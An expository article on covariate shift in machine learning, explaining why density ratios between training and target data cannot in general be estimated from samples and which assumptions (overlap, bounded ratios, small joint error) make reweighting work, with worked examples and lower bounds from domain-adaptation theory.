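# Why the density ratio between training and target data cannot be estimated in general, and which assumptions make reweighting work

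## Covariate shift, the density ratio and what reweighting needs

Covariate shift occurs when the input variables, or covariates, are distributed differently in a model's training data and in the data it is later used on, while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals whose patients differ in demographic make-up, though the same symptoms point to the same diseases in both. A model fitted at one hospital may do badly at the other because the fit depended mostly on kinds of patient who are rare there.

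The standard correction is to count some training examples more heavily than others. If old people are five times as common at the new hospital as in the training records, each old person's record counts five times. That factor is the density ratio, and statisticians call the correction reweighting, or importance weighting. With the right factors, it removes the bias exactly. But the factors have to be estimated from samples, and if the two distributions can be anything, no feasible number of samples is enough. This may matter less in practice, because many uses of the ratio need much less than the full ratio.

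### The reweighting identity

The probability of input x is p_train(x) in the training data and p_target(x) where the model will be used. Under covariate shift, these two differ, but the distribution of the label y given x is the same in both places. Target shift, the subject of *Learning under Target Shift* (2026), is a different problem in which the label frequencies change and the density ratio depends only on the label. Reweighting is mainly useful when target labels are unavailable, so the usual data are labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs.

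The density ratio, or weight, is w(x) = p_target(x)/p_train(x). Let L(x) be the model's expected loss at input x, averaged over the labels that x can have, and let E_train and E_target stand for averages over the two distributions. Then

E_train[w(x) · L(x)] = Σ p_train(x) · (p_target(x)/p_train(x)) · L(x)

= Σ p_target(x) · L(x) = E_target[L(x)],

with an integral in place of the sum when inputs are continuous. So an analyst who multiplies each training example's loss by its weight, and averages, gets an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target.

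Reweighting needs two assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which means that L(x) is the same function in the training and target data. The second is overlap, which means that p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_target(x) is. We can cancel p_train(x) only if overlap holds. Under overlap, every set of inputs with positive probability in the target also has positive probability in training.

Physicists and statisticians have used this identity since around 1950 in importance sampling, where they simulate from one distribution to compute averages under another. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied it to prediction and worked out when weighting helps. If the model class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true relation between input and label, the best weight in the limit of large samples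 is the density ratio. If the class is correctly specified, ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal, and reweighting wastes data. For moderate samples, the best weight lies somewhere between the density ratio and uniform weights, and Shimodaira proposed an information criterion for choosing it.

### Two age groups

Suppose the only input is an age group, with these shares:

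| Group | Share of training | Share of target | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Old | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

A model that errs on 5% of the young and 25% of the old has an error rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% on the training distribution, but 15% on the target. Weighting the training errors by the density ratio, which is 0.56 for the young and 5 for the old, recovers the target error rate. The young then contribute 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% = 2.5% and the old contribute 0.1 × 5 × 25% = 12.5%, for a total of 15%.

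Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. Only about 100 of 1,000 training examples are old people, and they now carry half the total weight. The second moment of the weights, which is the training-distribution average of w(x) squared, measures the added noise. Here it is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, against 1 when all weights are equal. Dividing the number of examples by the second moment gives the effective sample size, so 1,000 weighted examples count as about 360. Elvira, Martino and Robert explain in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that this formula approximates the number of examples, sampled directly from the target, that would give an estimate with the same variance. Survey statisticians know the same correction as Kish's design effect, and the software package described in *balance* (2023) computes it as a routine diagnostic.

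The formula is a useful rule of thumb, but it depends only on the weights, not on the quantity being averaged. Kish's version explicitly assumes that weights and outcomes are uncorrelated. In the example they are correlated, because the model errs more often on the heavily weighted people. Calculating the variance of the weighted error rate directly shows that the 1,000 examples are equivalent to about 207. If the two error rates were swapped, so that the model did badly on the young instead, they would be equivalent to about 740. Elvira and colleagues raise this objection among others, including that the version computed from observed weights never falls below 1 and so cannot reveal an estimate with infinite variance.

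### When a guarantee becomes empty

The second moment also appears in formal error bounds. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, treat it as the key quantity in how much computation the method needs. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the bound in its simplest form. If a function takes values between −1 and 1 and the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the mean squared error of the weighted average is at most four times the second moment divided by the number of examples. For the two age groups and 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.011, or a typical error of at most about 0.1.

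Suppose each person has ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each shifted as age was. Second moments multiply across independent attributes, and 2.78 to the tenth power is about 27,000. With 1,000 examples, the bound on the squared error is about 109. But two averages between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the squared error can never exceed 4. The bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than what is known without data. This happens even though the weights are known exactly and never exceed 5 to the tenth power. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) makes the general point that the bound is useful only once the number of samples reaches the second moment.

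The estimate can be accurate even when the bound is vacuous, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence suggests a smaller sample size here. This divergence is the average of log w(x) over the target distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a sample of roughly exp(KL) is both necessary and sufficient for accurate weighted averages, up to a factor that depends on how widely log w(x) varies over the target. The KL divergence is 0.51 for one attribute and 5.1 for ten, and exp(5.1) is about 165, far below 27,000. But the correction factor is large here because log w(x) has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Even one standard deviation either way gives a range from about 5 to about 5,000 examples.

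The exponential of the KL divergence never exceeds the second moment, but the gap between them can be arbitrarily large, because squaring the weights lets a few enormous values dominate the average, while taking logarithms dampens them. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the KL divergence is finite and the mean squared error is infinite. However, Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that in some limits reweighting fails when the sample grows more slowly than the second moment. The two results do not conflict, because Sanz-Alonso and Wang's condition ensures that a fixed share of the target carries weights comparable to the second moment, so large weights are no longer rare.

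To avoid these subtleties, much of the theory assumes a bounded ratio, meaning that w(x) never exceeds a constant B. The second moment equals the target average of w(x), so it is then at most B too. But a finite second moment does not imply a bounded ratio. In an example from Liu and colleagues, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x). The ratio grows without limit near zero, yet its second moment is only 2, less than for the two age groups. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give learning guarantees that need a finite second moment (the exponential of the second-order Rényi divergence) but do not require the weights to be bounded.

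### Where the weights come from

When there are only two age groups, the ratio can be estimated by counting. With 1,000 inputs each from the training and target data, the estimated share of old people is typically within about one percentage point of the true share in training and about one and a half points in the target, so the estimate of the weight 5 is typically off by about 10%.

Counting works because there are only two cells and a thousand people. Thirty yes-or-no attributes make more than a billion cells. If people spread out over them, nearly every cell is empty in both samples, and an occupied cell usually holds one person from one sample, so its ratio of counts is either zero or infinite. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) states that learning a distribution over d cells to within ε in total variation distance (the largest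 disagreement about the probability of any event) takes on the order of d/ε² samples, and that no method improves on this by more than a constant factor. For a billion cells and an ε of 0.1, that is around a hundred billion samples. With infinitely many cells, there is no distribution-free bound, meaning one that holds for every distribution.

That difficulty applies to learning each distribution, but the ratio could be simpler than either of them. For example, if training and target are the same highly irregular distribution, w(x) is 1 everywhere. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, made a similar argument for estimating the ratio directly, without first estimating the two densities, and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes direct estimation as the strategy that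 came to dominate. One common version trains a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs and computes the ratio from its probabilities. Direct estimation still faces the problem of the billion cells, but it replaces an assumption about two densities with an assumption about one ratio, which may be easier to believe.

### Three things one might want

How much these problems matter depends on what the weights are for. The most ambitious goal is to estimate the ratio accurately at every point. Some applications need this. For example, *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) discusses anomaly detection, where an input is suspicious because its own ratio is high.

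A more modest goal is to estimate the target average of one function, such as the error rate of an existing model. Adil and Błasiok (2025) study this problem separately in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*. The analyst sees the values of an unknown bounded function at training inputs, sees target inputs without values, and has to estimate the function's target average to within ε. Errors in individual weights do no harm if they cancel. Suppose people have thirty binary attributes but a model's error rate depends only on one of them, age group. Then estimating its target error takes two weights, one for each age group, instead of a billion or so for all combinations of attributes. Similarly, Gopalan and colleagues propose weights that are accurate on average over each set in a chosen collection. If the function can be anything, even its average cannot be estimated efficiently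 in general, and Adil and Błasiok conclude that either the function or the two distributions must be restricted.

An even more modest goal is a predictor that does well on the target, without an estimate of how well. This is sometimes possible without weights. For instance, Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, shows that when the true relation is linear, a linear regression fitted only to training data has an excess error on the target that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Critics of reweighting conclude that one should use a flexible enough model and omit the weights. Sugiyama and colleagues reply that very flexible models have very high variance, so one still has to choose how flexible the model should be. Cross-validation, the usual tool for that choice, scores candidate models on held-out training data, so it estimates the average loss on the training distribution instead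 of the target. Model selection therefore still requires estimating the target average. The reply seems right whenever one has to choose a model, but it does not affect the linear example.

So an estimated average or a predictor can still be accurate when the ratio is not recovered at every point. Even knowing the ratio everywhere may not be enough. In the case with ten attributes, every weight was known, but 1,000 examples still gave no usable bound on an average.

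### Too many samples, or too much computation

The density ratio is intractable here in the sense that any method needs too many samples. A problem can also be intractable because the samples suffice but extracting the answer takes too long, and Gopalan and colleagues give an example that is hard only in this second sense. The training inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. The target is either the same distribution or the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. In the first case every weight is 1. In the second, with a 128-bit seed, 256-bit outputs and no two seeds giving the same string, every target input has a weight of 2 to the power 128. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the cases apart. Yet someone with the generator's code and time to try every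 seed could almost certainly do so from a single target string. More computing power can overcome this kind of obstacle, at least in principle, but it can't make up for samples that don't contain the answer.

An assumption can help when there are too few samples. Call an assumption safe if it states a limit on the problem that is enough for a non-vacuous guarantee and that someone can defend for the task at hand. In the age-group example, suppose that whoever collects the training data makes sure each group supplies at least a tenth of it. Then no weight can exceed 10, whatever the target distribution, and 1,000 examples count as at least 100. This limit is easy to defend because it follows from how the data were collected. Covariate shift itself is harder to defend, because it assumes that people of the same age have the same distribution of labels in the training and target data, and no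 quantity of unlabelled inputs can test that.

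## Training and target inputs that never coincide

Covariate shift restricts the labels only at inputs that can occur in both the training and the target data. If no input can occur in both, the assumption holds whatever the labels are. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with no shared inputs. The training and target inputs look almost identical and covariate shift holds, yet the best classifier on the training data is wrong on nearly every target input.

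### Alternating points on a line

In this example, the possible inputs are 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. Training inputs are distributed uniformly over the odd-numbered points and always have label 0. Target inputs are distributed uniformly over the even-numbered points and always have label 1. The same rule (odd points are 0, even points are 1) gives the labels in both, so covariate shift holds, but overlap fails completely. The weight w(x) is zero at every training point, so reweighting would discard the whole training set. At a target point, computing the weight would mean dividing by zero.

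The learner chooses among threshold classifiers, which give label 1 to every point left of some cut and label 0 to the rest. A cut at the far left makes no training errors, and a cut at the far right makes no target errors, so the class contains a perfect classifier for each distribution. But any threshold classifier with zero training error misclassifies at least 999 of the 1,000 target points.

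A plot of the inputs would give no warning of this. In one sense the two distributions could not be further apart, since the set of odd points has probability 1 in training and 0 in the target. But no threshold classifier can treat odd and even points differently. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore compare only those sets on which two classifiers in the class can disagree. The set-based distance is

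d = max over A of |p_train(A) − p_target(A)|,

where A ranges over those sets. (Their definition has an extra factor of 2, which cancels in the bound below.) For threshold classifiers, the sets are the intervals between two cuts. Any interval contains as many odd points as even ones, give or take one, so d is only 0.001.

The restriction also makes it possible to estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample, which cannot be done for the largest difference over all sets if the distributions can be anything. The sample size needed to estimate d depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For threshold classifiers, given a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the true d exceeds the estimate by at most about 0.02, with 95% confidence.

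The other quantity that matters is the joint error, which is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on the two distributions:

λ = min over h of [training error of h + target error of h].

With alternating points, a threshold classifier is wrong on every training point left of its cut and every target point right of it. Wherever the cut goes, these add up to at least 0.999. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved that every classifier h in the class satisfies

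target error of h ≤ training error of h + d + λ.

Let h* be the classifier that attains λ. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most d more often on the target than in training, and in training they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. With alternating points and zero training error, the bound is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1. This is vacuous but tight, because the classifier that labels every point 0 has a target error of 1.

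### Two labellings that produce the same data

Ben-David and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better by using the unlabelled target inputs. They considered two possible labellings of the line. The alternating labelling gives 0 to odd points and 1 to even points, as before, and the constant labelling gives 0 to every point. Both agree with the training labels and satisfy covariate shift.

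The learner receives odd points with label 0 and even points with no labels whichever labelling is true, so its output is the same in both cases. At each even point, that output is right under exactly one of the two labellings, so its target errors under the two sum to 1. If it errs on 30% of the target under the alternating labelling, it errs on 70% under the constant one.

The samples are random, so which labelling causes more error can vary from sample to sample. One group contains all the samples after which the learner errs on at least half the target under the alternating labelling. After any other sample, the learner errs on more than half under the constant labelling. Either the group or its complement has probability at least 1/2, and an adversary who knows the algorithm can choose the labelling that corresponds to the more probable one. So for every algorithm and every sample size,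 some labelling makes the target error at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The argument extends to algorithms that make random choices. Guessing each label by tossing a coin has an expected error of 1/2. Enough data would have solved the problem with a billion cells, but here no quantity of training labels and unlabelled target inputs helps.

This proves that covariate shift and a small set-based distance are not enough for learning. The theorem holds for any class with finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough either. It places a different condition on the class, but threshold classifiers satisfy both conditions.

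By the bound above, a small distance and a small joint error λ are together enough for the learner to succeed by minimising only the training error. In the example, λ is 0.999 under the alternating labelling and 0 under the constant one. Someone justified in assuming a small λ could therefore rule out the alternating labelling and correctly label every point 0. Covariate shift adds nothing to these two assumptions and cannot replace either of them. Assuming that labels vary smoothly would also rule out the alternating labelling.

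The joint error λ cannot be checked without target labels, since the same data are compatible with a λ of 0 and a λ of 0.999. The distance can be checked, and one line of research uses this. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner may return no answer if it detects a shift in the inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and needs no assumption about the target inputs, but its error guarantee still contains λ.

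Sometimes one can defend a small λ on other grounds. If a spam filter is trained on some users' email and applied to another user's, a small λ means that one filter could work well for all of them. This is plausible if people mostly agree about what counts as spam. Ben-David and colleagues ask for assumptions like this, which an expert in the subject can judge.

The same ambiguity arises when weights are used only to estimate the error of an existing model. A classifier that labels every point 0 has a target error of 1 or 0, depending on which labelling is true. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only when the assumptions, the training distribution and the target inputs together fix the distribution of target labels. Covariate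 shift is a sufficient assumption if there is also overlap, which Garg and colleagues include in their definition.

### When reweighting helps and when it hurts

Ben-David and colleagues also criticise reweighting directly, with two examples that differ only in the target labels. In both, training inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and target inputs between 0.9 and 1. The training label is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. The weight is therefore 10 above 0.9 and 0 below it, so only about 100 of 1,000 training examples receive any weight.

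The best threshold classifier for the unweighted training data has its cut at 0.7. It errs only on the 10% of training inputs that lie above 0.9, but these are the only inputs that occur in the target. After reweighting, only these inputs count, and they all have label 1, so the cut moves to 1 as the samples grow.

| | Target label | Target error, unweighted | Target error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
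| Example 7 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Example 8 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Reweighting fails in Example 8 because covariate shift does not hold there. An input of 0.95 has label 1 in training and label 0 in the target. The density ratio is correct in both examples, and the reweighted loss correctly estimates what the target loss would be if inputs kept their training labels. The unweighted classifier succeeds in Example 8 by luck, because it is wrong about the training labels in just the region where the target labels have flipped. Since the learner's data are identical in the two examples, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that reweighting "cannot be trusted". That conclusion is too strong, because Example 8 shows only that reweighting can fail when the covariate shift assumption is wrong.

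Still, the analyst has to know which assumption is right, and the data may not be enough to determine that. Garg and colleagues give a milder example with two normal clusters whose proportions change between training and target. Both covariate shift and target shift, where only the label frequencies change, can produce the same training data and target inputs. The two assumptions imply different error rates, so a method that is correct under one is wrong under the other.

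When covariate shift and overlap both hold, target inputs can supply the information the learner lacks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case that amounts to three equally common training points in a row, with label 1 at the ends and 0 in the middle. The target contains only the middle point and one end, equally often. A linear classifier can get any two neighbouring points right, but not all three. Without target inputs, the learner cannot tell which end to misclassify, however many labelled training examples it has. With them, it can weight the two target points by 1.5 and the other end by 0, and reweighting finds a classifier that makes no errors on the target.

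To prove the companion theorem, Ben-David and colleagues alter Example 8 so that covariate shift holds. They replace the inputs above 0.9 with alternating points. Training inputs there fall on odd points and have label 1, while target inputs fall on even points and have labels that are either all 1 or all 0. The data are again the same in both cases, and any output's target errors in the two cases sum to 1. But the joint error λ is now small in both cases. If the target labels are 1, a cut at 1 misclassifies only the training inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, so λ is 0.2. If they are 0, a cut at 0.7 misclassifies only the training inputs above 0.9, so λ is 0.1. The set-based distance is 0.9. Shrinking the intervals makes both values of λ arbitrarily small and moves the distance towards 1.

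### Whether disjoint inputs are artificial

Ben-David and colleagues argue that the same phenomenon occurs when the target points missing from the training distribution are given a very small probability there. This is their reply to the objection that real distributions are rarely completely separate, and that anyone who uses weights assumes overlap anyway.

Suppose one training input in a billion falls on an even point. Overlap now holds, and w(x) is a billion at every even point. The second moment of the weights is also about a billion, so a million training examples count as about a thousandth of one example. The chance that a million examples include any even points is about 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time, the data are the same under both labellings, and the earlier argument still applies.

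Knowing the exact weights does not help. Suppose the alternating labelling is true and an analyst uses a million training examples to estimate the target error of the classifier that labels everything 0. The true error is 1. The reweighted estimate is 0 in 99.9% of samples. If a sample contains one even point, the estimate is that point's weight of a billion divided by the million examples, or 1,000. The estimate is unbiased because it averages to 1 over all samples, but it is never close to the true error in any one of them.

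Because even points now have a tiny probability in training, several billion examples would almost certainly include some labelled even points, and the learner could tell the two labellings apart. The number of examples needed is roughly one over the probability of the even points, so without a lower limit on that probability, no fixed number is enough for every case. A bounded density ratio sets such a limit, although Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove lower bounds on the number of examples needed that hold even with good overlap.

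Training and target inputs that barely overlap are also common. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that strict overlap, which bounds the density ratio above and below, becomes harder to satisfy as the number of variables grows. In the example with ten attributes, each shifted attribute multiplied the largest weight by 5. Under a fixed limit on the weights, each attribute can therefore shift less as more of them shift.

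In image recognition, training and target inputs sometimes don't overlap at all. Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, discuss two standard collections of digits, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). No image belongs to both, so covariate shift places no constraint on the labels. Researchers nevertheless transfer classifiers from one to the other, with mixed success. In one experiment, a pretrained network adapted from MNIST to SVHN got 15% of the house numbers right, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Randomly recolouring the training digits and their backgrounds raised this to 60%. The recolouring works because it builds in the true assumption that a digit's colour has nothing to do with its identity.

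*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies when assumptions about shared features are enough. In its illustration, inputs are points in a plane, and either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate gives the correct label in both training and target. The training labels identify the right coordinate if the other one predicts them badly. Unlabelled target inputs can also identify it, if they lie far from every training input along the wrong coordinate. But sometimes both coordinates fit the training labels and place the target inputs close to training inputs, yet imply different target labels. This is the same ambiguity as with alternating points, and only labelled target examples can resolve it, though a few are enough.

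### Measuring how much the data leave open

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, propose a measure of this ambiguity. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of training distribution, target distribution and labelling. Given the data, Bayes' rule then yields a probability for each label at each target input. The posterior target label uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, averaged over the target:

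U = E_target[ −Σ_y P(y | x, data) · log₂ P(y | x, data) ].

With two labels, U is 0 if the data determine every target label and 1 bit if both labels remain equally probable at every target input. The best learner picks the more probable label at each input, and e* is its error averaged over the labellings that are still possible. Dong and colleagues prove that every learner's error, averaged in the same way, is at least U²/4 + e*². For the alternating points, if the two labellings are equally probable beforehand, U is 1 and e* is 1/2, so the bound is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which the best learner attains.

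Examples from Dong and colleagues show that lack of overlap does not determine how difficult the problem is. In one, inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the two labels. The training inputs cover a quarter of the circle and all have the same label. If the target is the opposite quarter, every input there must have the other label, so U is 0. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, the line may cross it anywhere, so U is 0.72 bits (0.5 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms), and even the best learner errs on a quarter of the target. The density ratio is unusable in both cases, even though the more distant target is easier. The set-based distance ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the opposite quarter and 1 for the neighbouring one.

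U also depends on which set is used for training and which is the target. If the training inputs cover the arcs that the line must cross, they determine its position and leave no uncertainty about the remaining arcs. Exchanging training and target raises U from 0 to 0.72 bits, although any symmetric distance between the two stays the same.

In another example, the uncertainty falls in proportion to the overlap. The target inputs run from −1 to 1 and contain an unknown cut, while the training inputs run from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. U is again 0.72 bits. If the training inputs extend inwards to −0.5 and 0.5, they cover half the target range, and U halves to 0.36 bits provided the cut still lies in the gap.

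The unlabelled target inputs can even remove the uncertainty if the prior ties their position to the labels. In the last example, training inputs lie on a vertical segment and target inputs lie on a parallel segment that may be higher or lower. The boundary between labels always passes through the midpoints of both segments. The target inputs therefore determine the boundary, and one labelled training example determines which label belongs on each side. U is 0, although no input occurs in both distributions and the set-based distance is 1.

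All of this depends on the prior, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge practitioners often cannot specify precisely. If an analyst starts out 90% confident that the constant labelling of the line is true, U falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the best learner's expected error falls from 50% to 10%. But the data are no more informative than before, and if the alternating labelling is true, that learner gets every target point wrong.

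## A very large input space where the ratio never exceeds two

With the alternating points, the learner could fail because the training data contained no relevant labels. A bounded ratio rules this out. If no weight exceeds 2, every set of inputs is at least half as common in training as in the target, so at least about half the training examples are relevant. But the learner still has to find out which ones, and Ben-David and Urner proved that this can take a very large number of samples.

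### An unknown half of the inputs

Suppose there are N possible inputs. Training inputs are uniform over all N, and target inputs are uniform over half of them, a set U that the learner does not know. The weight is 2 for inputs in U and 0 for the rest. By the usual measures this is a mild shift. The second moment of the weights is 2, so an analyst who knew the weights would have an effective sample size of 500 from 1,000 examples. The KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

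Forty yes-or-no attributes give N = 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs. An analyst has 100,000 training inputs and 100,000 target inputs. Any input in the target sample must have a weight of 2. But reweighting requires the weights of the training examples, and the analyst can determine a training example's weight only if the same input also appears in the target sample. There are 10 billion pairs of one training and one target input, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matches is about 0.01. About 99% of the time, no inputs match and the analyst cannot determine the weight of any training example, because each weight is 0 or 2 with almost equal probability.

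Estimation methods can fill this gap only by making assumptions. If U is scattered at random, a method that averages over neighbouring inputs would give every training example a weight of about 1, which is effectively the same as not reweighting.

The problem is hard because U could be any half of the input space. The size of the space alone would not make it hard. Suppose the analyst knows that U consists of all inputs with a particular answer to one of the forty questions, but not which question or answer. Then there are only 80 candidates for U. Each additional target input rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 13 target inputs identify U about 99% of the time.

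### The lower bound

Suppose that all inputs in U have the same label and all other inputs have the opposite label. The learner knows this, but not whether the label in U is 0 or 1. It only has to choose between two classifiers, one that labels everything 0 and one that labels everything 1. One of them is perfect on the target, and a single labelled target input would show which. The class made up of these two classifiers has a VC dimension of 1, since it can give a single point either label but cannot give two points different labels.

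This could happen if the label determines who ends up in the target data. Suppose a patient's answers to forty questions determine whether they have a disease, and half of all possible sets of answers indicate it. The target inputs come from a clinic that treats either only people with the disease or only people without it. Covariate shift holds, because the same answers imply the same diagnosis everywhere. But someone with labelled records from the general population and unlabelled records from the clinic may be unable to tell which group the clinic treats.

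Both classifiers err on half the training distribution, so training error does not help choose between them. The set-based distance from the previous section is 0, because the two classifiers disagree either everywhere or nowhere. The joint error λ is 1/2, so the bound on the target error is 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, which is vacuous.

Let s be the number of labelled training examples and t the number of unlabelled target inputs. An algorithm succeeds if its target error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the theorem, if ε + δ is below 1/2, no algorithm succeeds on every problem of this kind when

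s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N).

For N = 2^40 and ε = δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 812,000, so the 200,000 samples above are too few. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels is a 100-bit input, so N = 2^100 and the learner needs at least 870 trillion samples, even though no weight exceeds 2 and there are only two classifiers to choose from.

### Why the square root appears

*Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the full proof, which uses a guessing game called the Left/Right problem. The points are split into two halves, left and right. A player receives one sample drawn uniformly from the left half, another drawn uniformly from the right half, and a third drawn uniformly from one of the two. The player has to guess which half the third sample came from.

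A player with a successful learning algorithm can use it to play this game. The player labels the left points 0 and the right points 1, then tosses a fair coin for each training example to decide which of the two samples it comes from. This gives a labelled sample from the uniform distribution on all N points. The player sets aside one point from the third sample and gives the rest to the algorithm as unlabelled target inputs. The player then guesses left if the resulting classifier labels the held-out point 0, and right if it labels the point 1. The guess is wrong with probability at most ε + δ, because the algorithm fails with probability at most δ and, when it succeeds, its classifier mislabels a new target input with probability at most ε.

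But the player can do better than chance only if some point occurs more than once, because U could be any half and so the names of the points carry no information. If all the points are different, swapping left and right gives data that are just as probable, so the player is wrong half the time. The overall probability of a wrong guess is therefore at least half the probability of seeing no repeats. For that probability to be at most ε + δ, the probability of a repeat must be at least 1 − 2(ε + δ), which is the factor in the theorem.

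Repeats become likely once the number of samples is around the square root of the number of possibilities. This is the birthday paradox: among 23 people, there is a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. In the example with two classifiers, a single match between a training example and a target input gives the answer, because it reveals the label of one point in U. When N = 2^40, the square root is about one million, and two million samples of each kind produce 3.6 matches on average and at least one match about 97% of the time.

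In the terms used by Dong and colleagues, if both labels for U are equally probable beforehand, a sample without matches leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty about each target label. The alternating points leave the same amount, even though here overlap holds and the ratio is at most 2. Unlike in that example, more data can eventually remove the uncertainty here.

### How many samples are enough

Urner also gives an algorithm that works for any class of finite VC dimension, provided that the ratio is bounded and the class contains a perfect classifier for the target. It discards every training example whose input does not occur in the target sample, then picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the rest. This is a crude form of reweighting, in which the estimated weights are all 0 or 1. The number of labelled examples it needs depends on the VC dimension, the desired accuracy and the limit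 on the ratio, but not on N. However, the number of unlabelled target inputs that is guaranteed to suffice is

t = 2N · ln(3N/δ)/ε.

With ε = δ = 0.1, the two results give these figures:

| Input length | Lower bound on all samples | Target inputs that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 790 | 360 million |
| 40 bits | 812,000 | 680 trillion |
| 100 bits | 870 trillion | 1.8 × 10^33 |

Ben-David and Urner call their upper bounds "almost matching", although the columns differ by a factor of almost a billion at 40 bits. They differ partly because the lower bound allows any division between labelled and unlabelled samples, while the algorithm uses few labels. The expected number of matches is s · t/N, so a learner with 100 labelled examples needs around N/100 target inputs to expect one match. With a fixed number of labels, the number of target inputs has to grow roughly in proportion to N,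 as in the upper bound apart from its logarithm. Using few labels and many target inputs may make sense when labels are hard to obtain and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, but it's still impractical for 40 bits.

### What the theorem implies for estimating weights

A learner that knew the weights could solve the problem by finding one training example with a weight of 2 and giving every target input that example's label. Five training examples would include at least one such example 97% of the time. The large number of samples is therefore needed only to find out the weights, and Urner concludes that any estimate of the ratio good enough for this task must require just as many.

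This is consistent with the learning guarantees of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, which assume that the weights are given. They cite an earlier analysis for the effect of estimating the weights, but Urner points out that this analysis assumes every labelled training input also occurs in the unlabelled target sample. Two independent samples of 100,000 from 2^40 points usually have no points in common.

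Even if labels vary smoothly, the learner can need too many samples when the inputs have many dimensions. Urner places the N points on a grid with spacing 1/L in a d-dimensional unit cube, so N = (L + 1)^d. If smoothness means that two inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart, every labelling of the grid is smooth. With L = 9 and d = 20, the grid has 10^20 points, and the learner needs at least 8 billion samples when ε + δ is at most 1/4. In two dimensions, the grid has only 100 points and the lower bound is about 7 samples. Smoothness is therefore much more useful in low dimensions, where copying the label of the nearest training example can work without any weights.

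Knowing more about the training labels can remove the difficulty. When no weight exceeds 2, a classifier's target error is at most twice its training error. If the learner knows a class of small VC dimension that contains a nearly perfect classifier for the training distribution, it can learn that classifier and ignore the target inputs. In the example, the best constant classifier has a training error of 1/2, so the bound only guarantees that its target error is at most 1. Ben-David notes that this drawback arises whenever the lowest achievable training error is well above zero.

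*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an algorithm that needs no limit on the ratio. It assumes that a known class of finite VC dimension contains the true labelling of all inputs, and it lets the classifier abstain. The algorithm first learns an ordinary classifier, then separates the inputs that this classifier labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it trains further classifiers to recognise inputs that clearly come from the target and not from training, and it abstains on these. It is guaranteed to mislabel at most a share ε of target inputs and to abstain on at most a share ε of training inputs. It may abstain more often on the target, by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the distributions do not overlap at all, it may abstain on every target input.

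### Why samples cannot show that the ratio is bounded

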